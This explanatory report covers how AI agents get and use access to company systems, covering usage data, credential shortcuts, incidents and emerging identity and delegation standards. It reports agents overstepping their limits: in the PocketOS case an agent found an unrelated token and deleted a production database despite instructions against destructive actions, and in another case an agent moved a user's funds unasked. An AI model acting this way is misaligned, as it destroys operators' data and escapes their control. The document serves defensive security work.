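Another approach is to count the tools that developers publish. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP repositories and classified each by whether it reads data, analyses it or changes something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

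Stein is careful to distinguish downloads from tool calls. Download counts record installations, and the study treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The counts exclude remote servers that need no installation, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The trend is still informative because much of it came from general tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can reach every site where someone has signed it in, whereas a tool built to look up orders can be limited to orders.

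### What agents do with their access

Usage logs come closest to measuring the access agents actually use, but few organisations have them at scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude models. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Of the actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

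Some calls involved sensitive systems. Claude identified groups of calls to retrieve patients' medical records, install fixes in production web applications and trade cryptocurrency. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of that involvement as upper bounds.

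The 0.8% would be a poor guide to the refund agent. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit and test files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic sampled individual calls, which gives long tasks more weight. At least one of the three actions in the kettle case was irreversible by Anthropic's definition, which includes emails to customers.

Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, newer users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for code that a developer can test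 before release, but less reassuring for disclosures and payments, where stepping in afterwards may be too late.

These data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and usage has grown since. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic noted that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

Pluto's logs are more recent and focus on risky activity. In September and October 2026, Pluto recorded 74,037 findings of medium risk or higher in AI conversations. Tool misuse, in which agents used legitimately granted tools in ways that put data or systems at risk, made up 55% of these findings. Prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal made up less than 1%. An agent had deleted a folder and its contents on 47% of the machines with a critical alert.

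These are automated pattern matches that Pluto has not confirmed as attacks, and deleting a folder is often a normal part of programming. The 55% for tool misuse is a share of findings, not of sessions. Pluto automatically rated about 10% of coding sessions as medium risk or higher, compared with 3.2% of sessions that produced other output, such as documents. The low figure for prompt injection may be an undercount, and a single successful injection could do more damage than many careless deletions.

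Zorz also reports that 94% of Pluto's heavy-use organisations had at least one session with permission prompts switched off. Heavy use means 1,000 or more sessions a month with a reported permission setting, so an organisation could count towards the 94% if prompts were off in only one session in a thousand. The figure shows that staff at nearly all of these organisations can turn the prompts off, but not how often they do.

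### What incident counts leave out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera, presents one of the larger collections of misuse. Cyera started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online forums. It cleaned and sorted them with a series of prompts to a Claude model, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 business-relevant cases of damage by agents, including 188 with no outside attacker.

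In one of Cyera's examples, a user asked Claude Code to close a particular cryptocurrency position. The agent moved nearly the whole available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, into another of the user's trading accounts. The user's credentials allowed this transfer, which the user had not asked for. The evidence for this case, and for several of Cyera's others, is a complaint the user posted on GitHub.

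Cyera's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 instead of 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, or the categories may include cases with an attacker, but Cyera doesn't explain the difference. Three incidents described as separate each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so the same incident may have been counted more than once. The collection also includes incidents in which robotaxis stranded passengers, which have little to do with access to company systems.

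Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. Its later blog series, including *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), promotes the launch of its Agent Guardian product. But the company is probably right that public reports miss many cases, especially leaked credentials and excessive permissions that staff correct quietly.

The main limitation is that the 188 cases can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many actions they took. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Agents may have become more dangerous, but the number of agents was also growing quickly, and people may have become more likely to report what went wrong. The collection does show that agents can cause serious damage with access they were given, without help from an attacker.

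### How a company can measure its own agents

A company can get better figures for itself than any of these sources can provide, because it can inspect its own permissions and logs. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from a company that sells identity software, suggests starting with where the agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. A fuller inventory would also record credentials and owners:

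1. List the agents. Asking each department is a start, but staff forget some and don't know about others. The security team should also check bills from model providers, applications that employees have approved through OAuth, and MCP settings on developers' computers.
2. List every credential each agent holds or can find, including keys in files it can read. Record the account each credential belongs to, when it expires and what else uses it.
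3. List the systems each credential opens. The team should get this from the systems' own permission settings, because an agent's instructions may mention only the order database while its key opens the payroll as well.
4. Mark what the agent can change in each system. Payments, deletions, software releases and changes to permissions deserve their own entries.
5. Name an owner for each agent, and someone who can stop it.

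On the last step, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief for the limits on its access. He added that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production.

The retailer's inventory might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Agent | Credential | Systems reached | What it can change | Owner |
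|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | One-hour OAuth token | 2 million customer records, refund service | Pays refunds of up to $500 | Head of support |
| Coding agent | Developer's API key with no expiry date | Code repository, build pipeline | Code and software releases | Nobody named |
| Sales assistant | Employee's own login | Customer records, email | Edits records, sends email | Sales manager |

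The coding agent needs attention first because its key doesn't expire, it can release software, and nobody is responsible for it. A survey respondent at the retailer might never have heard of the agent, and an internet scan would miss it if it ran on the developer's laptop.

The inventory lists the access granted, and the logs can show how it is used. Over 30 days the refund agent handles 12,000 requests. If each concerns a different customer, it opens 12,000 records, or 0.6% of those it can read. Reviewers then check a random 300 of the requests and find three in which the agent misused its access, for example by refunding an order the customer hadn't mentioned. The best estimate is therefore misuse in 1% of requests, or about 120 a month. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 25 to 350 requests. Sampling error is the right measure of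 uncertainty here because the reviewers chose the requests at random and there was no non-response.

The retailer could not do the same for its sales assistant. The assistant signs in as the employee, so the customer-record system logs both her actions and the assistant's under her name. Unless the assistant keeps its own log, the retailer can list what the assistant could have done but can't tell which changes it made.

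## What static credentials leave uncovered

The sales assistant's borrowed login is one of four common shortcuts for connecting an agent to company systems. Teams also put an API key in a configuration file, share one service account among several agents, or run an agent under someone's local user account.

*Back to the Future*, a NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo (27 August 2026), criticises these practices. It draws on public comments on the NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

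Suppose the refund agent returns $40 to a customer for the broken kettle (this case and all the retailer's figures below are invented). Ideally, its authority for that payment would name the agent, refer to the customer's complaint, cover only this order and expire when the agent closes the request. Each of the shortcuts omits most of this information.

### An API key in a configuration file

An API key is often the quickest way to get a prototype working. A developer copies the key into a settings file, and the agent can call the service within minutes. Nobody has to set up an authorisation server or decide which permissions the agent needs. The team may then put the prototype into production with the same key.

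If the refund agent used a static key, the refund service couldn't identify who had sent a request or which complaint the refund was for. The key would also work for every order until someone replaced it.

Some providers offer API keys that work for only one project, so Fisher and Galluzzo are too sweeping when they write that API keys provide "broad, unscoped access". But even a key limited to one project doesn't identify the agent's task or the person it is working for.

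Keys also spread. Fisher and Galluzzo note that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An agent can spread them further, because it reads files as part of its work and may repeat what it finds. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, then read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked working passwords.

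### Why a bearer token proves nothing about its holder

An ordinary OAuth token has scopes and an expiry time, but it is still a bearer token. Under the 2012 standard by Jones and Hardt, anyone who has a bearer token can use it without proving they hold a cryptographic key.

When the refund service receives such a token, it can check the signature to confirm that the authorisation server issued the token and that nobody has altered it. It then checks the expiry time and the scopes. If an attacker copies the token from a log and sends it from another computer, every check gives the same result because the service receives the same string. The token may contain the refund agent's name, but the name identifies only the original recipient, and someone else may be presenting the token.

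IDPro, a professional association for people who work on digital identity, contrasts bearer tokens with client-bound tokens, which are cryptographically tied to one program. To use a client-bound token, the program has to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

### A service account that several agents share

A shared service account saves administrative work. A team that adds another agent can reuse an account whose permissions are known to work, and the account remains usable when an employee leaves.

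Suppose the retailer runs three agents under one account. One pays refunds, one changes delivery addresses, and one reads purchase histories to plan promotions. The account needs the permissions of all three, so the promotions agent can also pay refunds. If $400 goes to the wrong customer, the refund service's log shows only the shared account. Staff might work out which agent was responsible by comparing the time of the refund with each agent's own log, if those logs exist. Disabling the account to stop the promotions agent would also stop refunds and address changes.

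In guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity with narrow privileges. They warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while its actions look legitimate in the audit log. A separate identity would not prevent this, but it would let investigators see which agent to examine.

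### An employee's own login

An agent with an employee's password can use every system she uses, and no administrator has to do anything. Fisher and Galluzzo say people commonly give agents both personal and work credentials. They expect the practice to continue for consumer services until the secure method is also the easy one.

When an agent borrows an employee's login, the logs show only her name. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they can't credibly deny it. Fisher and Galluzzo consider non-repudiation especially important for financial transactions and sharing health information. At the retailer, managers might blame the employee for a refund the agent paid, or she might blame the agent for one she paid herself. According to Kotz, two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, asked NIST for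 records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did.

A supervisor's login gives access to every system her job requires. If she lends it to an AI agent that handles refunds, the agent can also open payroll, and it keeps this access until she changes the password or the company closes her account.

An agent can also get a user's login while it works. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more information about a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent could use it to request a password and then act as the user. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but protection depends on developers following that advice and users refusing such requests.

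### An agent under a local user account

Many developers like to work on their own computers, where an agent can use their existing files and tools without being given a password. The operating system attaches permissions to the user's account, so a program can generally read whatever the user who started it can. This may include keys from unrelated projects and the browser files that keep the user signed in to websites.

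When an employee runs an agent on her computer, the computer records the agent's commands under her account. The agent can open any file she can, not only those for the project she asked it to work on. Her permissions remain after the agent finishes, so the next agent she runs has the same access. The company may not know that the agent exists, since local installations are hard to include in a central register.

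Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running a local agent in a sandbox, such as a container that limits which files and systems it can reach. If the retailer put a coding agent in a container with only one project folder, the agent couldn't read keys stored elsewhere on the laptop, but it could still find a key left in that folder.

### PocketOS: a token for web addresses that could delete a database

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It used a Railway token, and Railway hosted the database. Cursor and Railway are separate companies, although Leib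 (2026) called Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

In Crane's account, the deletion happened as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
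3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single request with this token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour, but nobody disputes that the agent sent the request.

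Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete production data. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Crane's token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. He admitted that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

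Railway's description of its own tokens is probably more accurate than Crane's on this point. But Crane's complaint is still reasonable, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and he doesn't mention any restriction on what it can do there. Railway also offered OAuth with more detailed permissions, but designed it for outside applications acting for a user.

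A token limited to staging would therefore have prevented the loss of the production volume. But Crane may have needed to manage web addresses in production, and a token limited to production could still have deleted the database unless Railway also restricted it to web-address operations. Only that restriction fits Crane's purpose in creating the token.

A short token lifetime would probably also have stopped the agent, if Crane had created the token well before the incident. Suppose a developer at the retailer leaves a token in a file and forgets it for 90 days. A one-hour token would work for about 0.05% of that time, while a token without an expiry date would work throughout.

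Neither change would have stopped the agent from deciding to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. With a valid staging token, it could still have destroyed test data. Crane says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions, and concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The authorisation system has to enforce the prohibition because the model may not follow it.

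PocketOS eventually got its data back. When Crane wrote his post, the company had restored only a three-month-old backup. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and its chief executive told Leib that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway has since delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The delay helps regardless of which token the agent holds, as long as someone notices the deletion within that time.

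### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens for hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other systems, including their Salesforce records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to copy those records without involving the chatbot.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, or why it kept the tokens in that cloud environment.

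Drawing on Google's investigation, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August. They counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieved details, using one query to request up to 10,000 cases. They searched the copied data for passwords and access keys that could get them into other systems.

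Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Some others may still have been investigating or may not have wanted to disclose the result, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Google overestimated.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens. Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce because of a security issue, but didn't mention the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google published its warning six days later.

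Because the attackers presented genuine tokens, Salesforce could not tell them apart from Drift by the credential alone. Larsen and colleagues told customers to review the activity of the Drift connection user, the identity the integration ran under, and to look for particular network addresses and software names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Investigators had to rely on traces like these, which a more careful attacker could have disguised.

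Narrower access would have reduced the damage. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. A company that needed the connection could have excluded support cases from it if the chatbot didn't use them. People sometimes paste credentials into support requests, so this could have kept some passwords and keys away from the attackers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its Salesforce system. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity associated with them.

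Limits on access did contain one part of the attack. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the tokens could open only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. But even the narrowest useful token would have exposed the data the chatbot needed, such as contact details for potential buyers.

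Shorter token lifetimes would probably have helped less here than at PocketOS. The attackers stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Even if each access token had lasted only an hour, they could have obtained new ones.

If the refresh tokens had also expired quickly, the attackers would have had less time, and tokens for abandoned connections might already have been useless. But an active chatbot keeps renewing its access, so there would always have been working tokens to steal. The attackers had automated the export and may have needed only hours for each company. If they still had access to Drift's cloud environment, they could also have collected replacement tokens there.

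Binding the tokens to Drift would have made a copied token useless on its own, but it would have protected customers only if Salesloft had kept the secret keys where the attackers could neither reach nor use them. Salesloft says its measures after the breach included new credentials, shorter sessions on internal systems and the lowest privileges each function needs.

### Which of these faults are old

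Fisher and Galluzzo concede that many of these problems "are not new" and have troubled identity management for decades. One could conclude that companies just need to manage their keys better, and that agents make little difference.

This is largely right for Salesloft Drift. The thieves were people using an automated script, and the chatbot mattered only because its owner held tokens for so many companies. A calendar application with the same connections would have exposed the same records.

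Many of the problems in the PocketOS case are also old. The token was too powerful and was stored in a readable file, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. An intruder or a careless engineer could have caused the same loss.

The agent's search for another credential is a newer problem. A conventional deployment script uses the key its author specified and normally stops with an error if that key fails. When the PocketOS agent had a credential problem, it found a different token and used it. A forgotten key used to be dangerous mainly when an intruder or a careless employee found it, but now an agent on the same computer can find and use it during routine work. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find "orphaned credentials", which no longer have a responsible owner, and use them to gain more access.

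Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. Railway had an interest in emphasising the agent's part in the incident, and Crane in emphasising the vendors' part. One incident also can't show how often agents search for credentials, but a company doesn't need to know that to remove unused keys.

Agents also make old credentials accumulate faster. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that companies commonly give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them. If the retailer started a new agent for each of its 400 daily refund requests and gave each one a key without an expiry date, it would have 12,000 working keys after 30 days, nearly all belonging to agents that had already finished. Giving every agent the same key would avoid this buildup but bring back the problems of a shared account.

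NIST has begun to publish guidance on replacements for static credentials. It finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September (NIST, 2026), and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on agent identity in October. But new credentials will do little good if an agent can still access the old ones. Before the retailer installs a coding agent on a developer's laptop, it should search the laptop for keys, revoke those that nobody needs, and move the rest out of files that the agent can read.

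## Giving an agent its own identity and short-lived delegated access

Once the retailer has cleared the old keys off its machines, the refund agent needs a new way to sign in. The retailer has to give the agent an identity it can prove, decide whose authority the agent will use, and issue it a narrow token for each task. Most of the parts already exist, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to fit them together. It is a draft written for the IETF, which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards. The retailer and all its details below, including the figures, are invented.

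### Registering the agent and proving its identity

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with a job to do. Companies already have ways to identify workloads, such as the widely used SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, with the company's domain followed by a path such as `agents/refunds`. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group, is developing a more general scheme that includes SPIFFE identifiers.

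The retailer enters the agent in a register with its identifier, its owner and the services it may use. But any program could claim the identifier, so the agent also has to prove that the identifier is its own. It can do this without a stored password:

1. The retailer's platform starts the refund agent.
2. A provisioning service gathers evidence about the new program, such as which container it is running in and which version of the software it contains.
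3. The service compares this evidence with the rules for the refund agent's identifier.
4. If the evidence matches, the service issues a certificate that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key pair. The agent keeps the private key.
5. The certificate lasts for an hour, say. Before it expires, the service repeats the check and issues a new one.

To prove its identity to the order system, the agent signs a message with its private key, and the order system checks the signature against the certificate.

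Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any of these credentials. The program around the model holds the key and signs the requests, so a customer who tricks the model into repeating everything it has read still won't get the key. But if a customer tricks the model into requesting an unwarranted refund, the program will sign that request too. The certificate proves which program is calling, and it doesn't change when the model reads a malicious message.

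SPIFFE also takes work to run. Prakash (2026), who proposes a different identity protocol in *AIP*, notes that SPIFFE needs dedicated servers and argues that it issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. Prakash's tests did not measure how long issuing one takes. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, and a company that already uses it for other programs can probably add agents without much trouble.

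### Acting for a user or on its own account

Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to get authority through OAuth. If a user signs in and approves the agent's request, the access token identifies both the user and the agent. Otherwise, the agent can authenticate with its own certificate and get a token that identifies only the agent.

ServiceNow's dynamic users and AI users reflect the same choice. An agent with its own account needs its own limits, but such an account suits overnight jobs, which run when nobody is signed in. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) would not allow this, because it requires every agent to work under a user's delegation. A manager could perhaps meet that requirement by approving the overnight job in advance, but she would then be answerable for actions she had not seen.

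The refund agent could act for either of two users. The customer who reported the broken kettle started the process, and her sign-in could limit the agent to reading her own orders. But she has no authority to pay herself a refund, so she can't delegate it to the agent. A support employee could instead assign the complaint to the agent, which would then act for the employee.

### A token that names the employee and the agent

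OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The agent sends the retailer's authorisation server evidence of the employee's sign-in, called the subject token, and evidence of its own identity, called the actor token. The server checks both, applies the retailer's policy and issues a new token. For the kettle refund, it could contain these fields:

| Field | Invented value | Purpose |
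|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The retailer's authorisation server | Identifies the issuer |
| `sub` | Employee 2716 | Identifies the person the agent acts for |
| `act` | `agents/refunds` | Identifies the agent that is acting |
| `client_id` | `refund-agent` | Gives the agent's OAuth registration |
| `aud` | The refund service | Names the only service that should accept the token |
| `authorization_details` | Refund order 58213, at most $40 | Describes the permitted action |
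| `iat` and `exp` | 10:00 and 10:10 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Ties the token to the agent's key |
| `jti` | A unique number | Lets staff find this token in the logs |

Without the `act` and `client_id` fields, the token would identify only the employee to the refund service, as if she had lent the agent her password. The agent needs a second token to look up the order, because the order system should reject a token whose `aud` field names the refund service.

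The `cnf` field makes this a client-bound token, so a copy is useless without the agent's key. Under the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard, the agent uses its private key to sign a short message for each request. The refund service checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint in the token. An intruder who controls the agent's computer can probably still get requests signed there.

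Developers also have to check that the authorisation server has tied the token to the key. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell warn in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026) that a server might silently ignore the agent's proof and return a token without the `cnf` field, and they recommend that the program check for the field.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization, message by message

The agent may also need services outside the company. Suppose the retailer keeps its support tickets with a software company that offers access through an MCP server. Under ordinary MCP authorisation, each employee has to approve the connection to each server herself. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) moves the decision to the retailer's identity provider, the service where employees sign in to their work applications. WorkOS, which sells identity software, dates EMA's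 stable release to June 2026.

EMA relies on a signed token called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, which Parecki and colleagues define. For the retailer's tickets, the messages would be as follows:

1. The support employee opens the application that runs the agent. The application sends her browser to the retailer's identity provider, where she signs in.
2. The identity provider sends a code back through her browser. The application exchanges the code for an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, intended only for this application.
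3. The application sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG for the ticket company, listing the scopes it wants.
4. The identity provider confirms that the ID token belongs to this application. It then applies the retailer's policy, which can depend on the employee's groups and role, and may grant fewer scopes than the application requested. If the policy allows access, it returns an ID-JAG addressed to the ticket company's authorisation server.
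5. The application sends the ID-JAG to that server and authenticates with its own credentials. The server checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the application's identity. It matches the employee to an account, applies its own policy and returns an access token.
6. The application calls the ticket company's MCP server with the access token, as many times as the task requires.

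The employee sees only the sign-in. If she later needs a second approved server, the application can repeat steps 3 to 6 without involving her.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (EMA) determines which employees can reach which servers, through which applications and with which scopes, but not what the agent does once it is connected. It leaves the server's operator to translate the scopes into permissions. If the ticket company treats a scope for editing tickets as permission to edit any ticket the employee can edit, an agent with that scope could close all of them.

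The ID-JAG always identifies the application but may not identify the agent, and one application can run many agents. Parecki and colleagues let the application submit an actor token, but leave the rules for handling it to future extensions. They warn that without such rules, a program could combine a valid user token with the token of an unrelated or less trusted agent, and so overstate the agent's authority.

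Their examples also show that a short-lived grant can lead to a long-lived token. In one, the ID-JAG lasts 300 seconds, but the application exchanges it for an access token that lasts 86,400 seconds (one day). These lifetimes are illustrations, not requirements, but a company that wants ten-minute access still has to check how long each server's access tokens last.

EMA could also increase the number of systems an agent can reach. In its announcement, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) team says most tools stay switched off because of the work of approving each server. Under EMA, an employee's application connects at first login to every server that an administrator has approved for her. She then sees fewer prompts, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees MCP, argues that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. But a malicious instruction in a customer's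 message may then reach an agent connected to twenty servers instead of two. Administrators should therefore approve servers only for the groups that need them.

Okta was the first identity provider to support EMA. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and Anthropic have added support on the application side, and Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several others have added it on the server side. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* described the company's version as a beta with a waiting list. A company can use the extension only if its identity provider, the application and the server all support it. WorkOS adds that the server's operator must already accept sign-ins from the customer's identity provider.

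### Asking for one refund instead of a general permission

The `authorization_details` field in the retailer's token is more specific than a scope such as `refunds.write`. It comes from Rich Authorization Requests, a standard that lets a program describe the access it wants in a structured form. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, an application's request to read messages in a chat service lists the type of access, the action and the kind of data. The refund agent's request would list the order number and a maximum of $40.

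The authorisation server can reduce the amount or remove part of the request before it issues the token. But the refund service also has to enforce the order number and amount in the token. If it checks only that the token permits refunds, the agent could still use the token for a different order. Someone also has to decide separately whether $40 is the right refund to request for order 58213.

The agent's access token can also be copied after the request arrives. The retailer's refund service might consist of several small programs that separately check the order, update the accounts and instruct the bank. If these programs pass the token to one another, it may end up in several logs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service exchange it for a transaction token, which records a unique transaction number and details such as the amount. A thief who copied the transaction token could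 not use it to start another refund or to change the amount from $40 to $400.

Prakash objects that transaction tokens give every program in the sequence the same authority instead of narrowing it at each step. Kasselman and colleagues call the transaction token "downscoped", but they are comparing it with the access token it replaces. Both descriptions can be correct. The program that checks the order would hold a token for this refund only, but it could use the same token to instruct the bank unless the bank program checked who was calling.

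### Systems that accept only a key

Older systems may not accept any of these tokens. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its own credential for one that such a system accepts. A credential broker can make the exchange for the agent, or it can use the old system's key on the agent's behalf without sharing the key with the agent.

Suppose the retailer's stock system accepts only an API key. The refund agent sends its request to the broker and authenticates with its certificate. The broker checks that this agent may look up stock, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The key never reaches the agent or the model, so a prompt injection can't reveal it.

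The stock system will still record every request under the same key, so the broker has to log which agent made each one and for which task. It also has to reject requests the agent shouldn't make, because otherwise the agent can do anything the key allows, even though it never sees the key. Because a broker holds many keys, a break-in there could do as much harm as the theft of Drift's tokens.

### Passing work to another agent

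The refund agent might ask another agent to examine a photo of the broken kettle. The photo agent needs to open that one image, not pay refunds. With an ordinary token, the refund agent can either hand over its full access or ask the authorisation server for a narrower token. The March 2026 version of *Attenuating Agent Tokens*, an IETF draft, argues that contacting the server at every step is impractical for agents that make rapid calls, work across organisations or have unreliable connections.

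Another option is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a function called HMAC. It combines a secret key and a message into a short code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the retailer's server has a secret key *k*:

- The server computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token number) and gives the refund agent the token number and *s*₀.
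- The refund agent adds the restriction "order 58213 only" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order 58213 only").
- It adds "read photos only" and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read photos only").
- It gives the photo agent the token number, both restrictions and *s*₂.

The photo agent can add a third restriction by using *s*₂ as the next key. It can't remove "read photos only", because that requires *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. The photo service knows *k*, so it can recompute the codes from the beginning, check that the last one matches and apply the restrictions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls this property "a natural fit for delegation chains".

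But every service that checks a macaroon needs *k*, and could therefore create new tokens. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, and Prakash both make this objection. It matters little if the retailer runs both services, but a great deal if another company runs the photo service. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. A service can check a Biscuit token with the issuer's public key, but can't use that key to create tokens.

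AIP, Prakash's protocol, builds on Biscuit. The issuer signs a first block that sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the work on. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block, which must name the recipient, give a reason and stay within the limits of the previous block. The refund agent's block could let the photo agent use only the photo tool, for five minutes. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block that records the result and its cost, but this is only its own account unless someone else checks and signs it.

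Prakash tested AIP against six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts at each, and it rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but they didn't stop an agent from delegating more times than permitted or from delegating without giving a reason. The results show that the software follows its own rules, but they are weaker evidence of security than the number 600 suggests, because the attempts mostly repeated the same few checks and AIP itself introduced the requirement to give a reason. A malicious agent could satisfy that requirement by inventing a reason.

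A budget in AIP is a ceiling written into one token, and the token doesn't keep track of spending. If the refund agent gave two other agents tokens with a $40 budget each, they could spend $80 between them. One agent might also use the same token twice. Prakash leaves it to the surrounding system to enforce the total, so the refund service would have to add up the payments itself.

Narrowing a token's permissions cannot stop an agent from misusing the permissions it still has. Prakash puts this problem outside the protocol's scope. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes permissions tied to a purpose, cites earlier research suggesting that access control alone may not prevent leaks when several agents work together. For example, if the photo shows the customer's address, the photo agent can include the address in its reply, even though its token only allows it to read that photo.

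### Does OAuth suit repeated delegation?

Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth suits fixed services better than agents that delegate to other agents. A token's contents don't change after the server issues it, and an agent may attempt actions that nobody listed in the scopes. Each further delegation may require another token nested inside the last. They propose storing delegations as relationships between users, agents and resources, and checking these whenever an agent makes a request.

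The `act` field can contain earlier agents, nested inside one another, so Prakash overstates the problem in writing that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authorisation. The September version of *Agent Delegation Chain* more accurately objects that the service receiving the token considers only the current agent when it decides on access, and that the earlier agents are listed for auditors. The authorisation server therefore has to check that the refund agent had the right to involve the photo agent when it issues the token, because the photo service won't.

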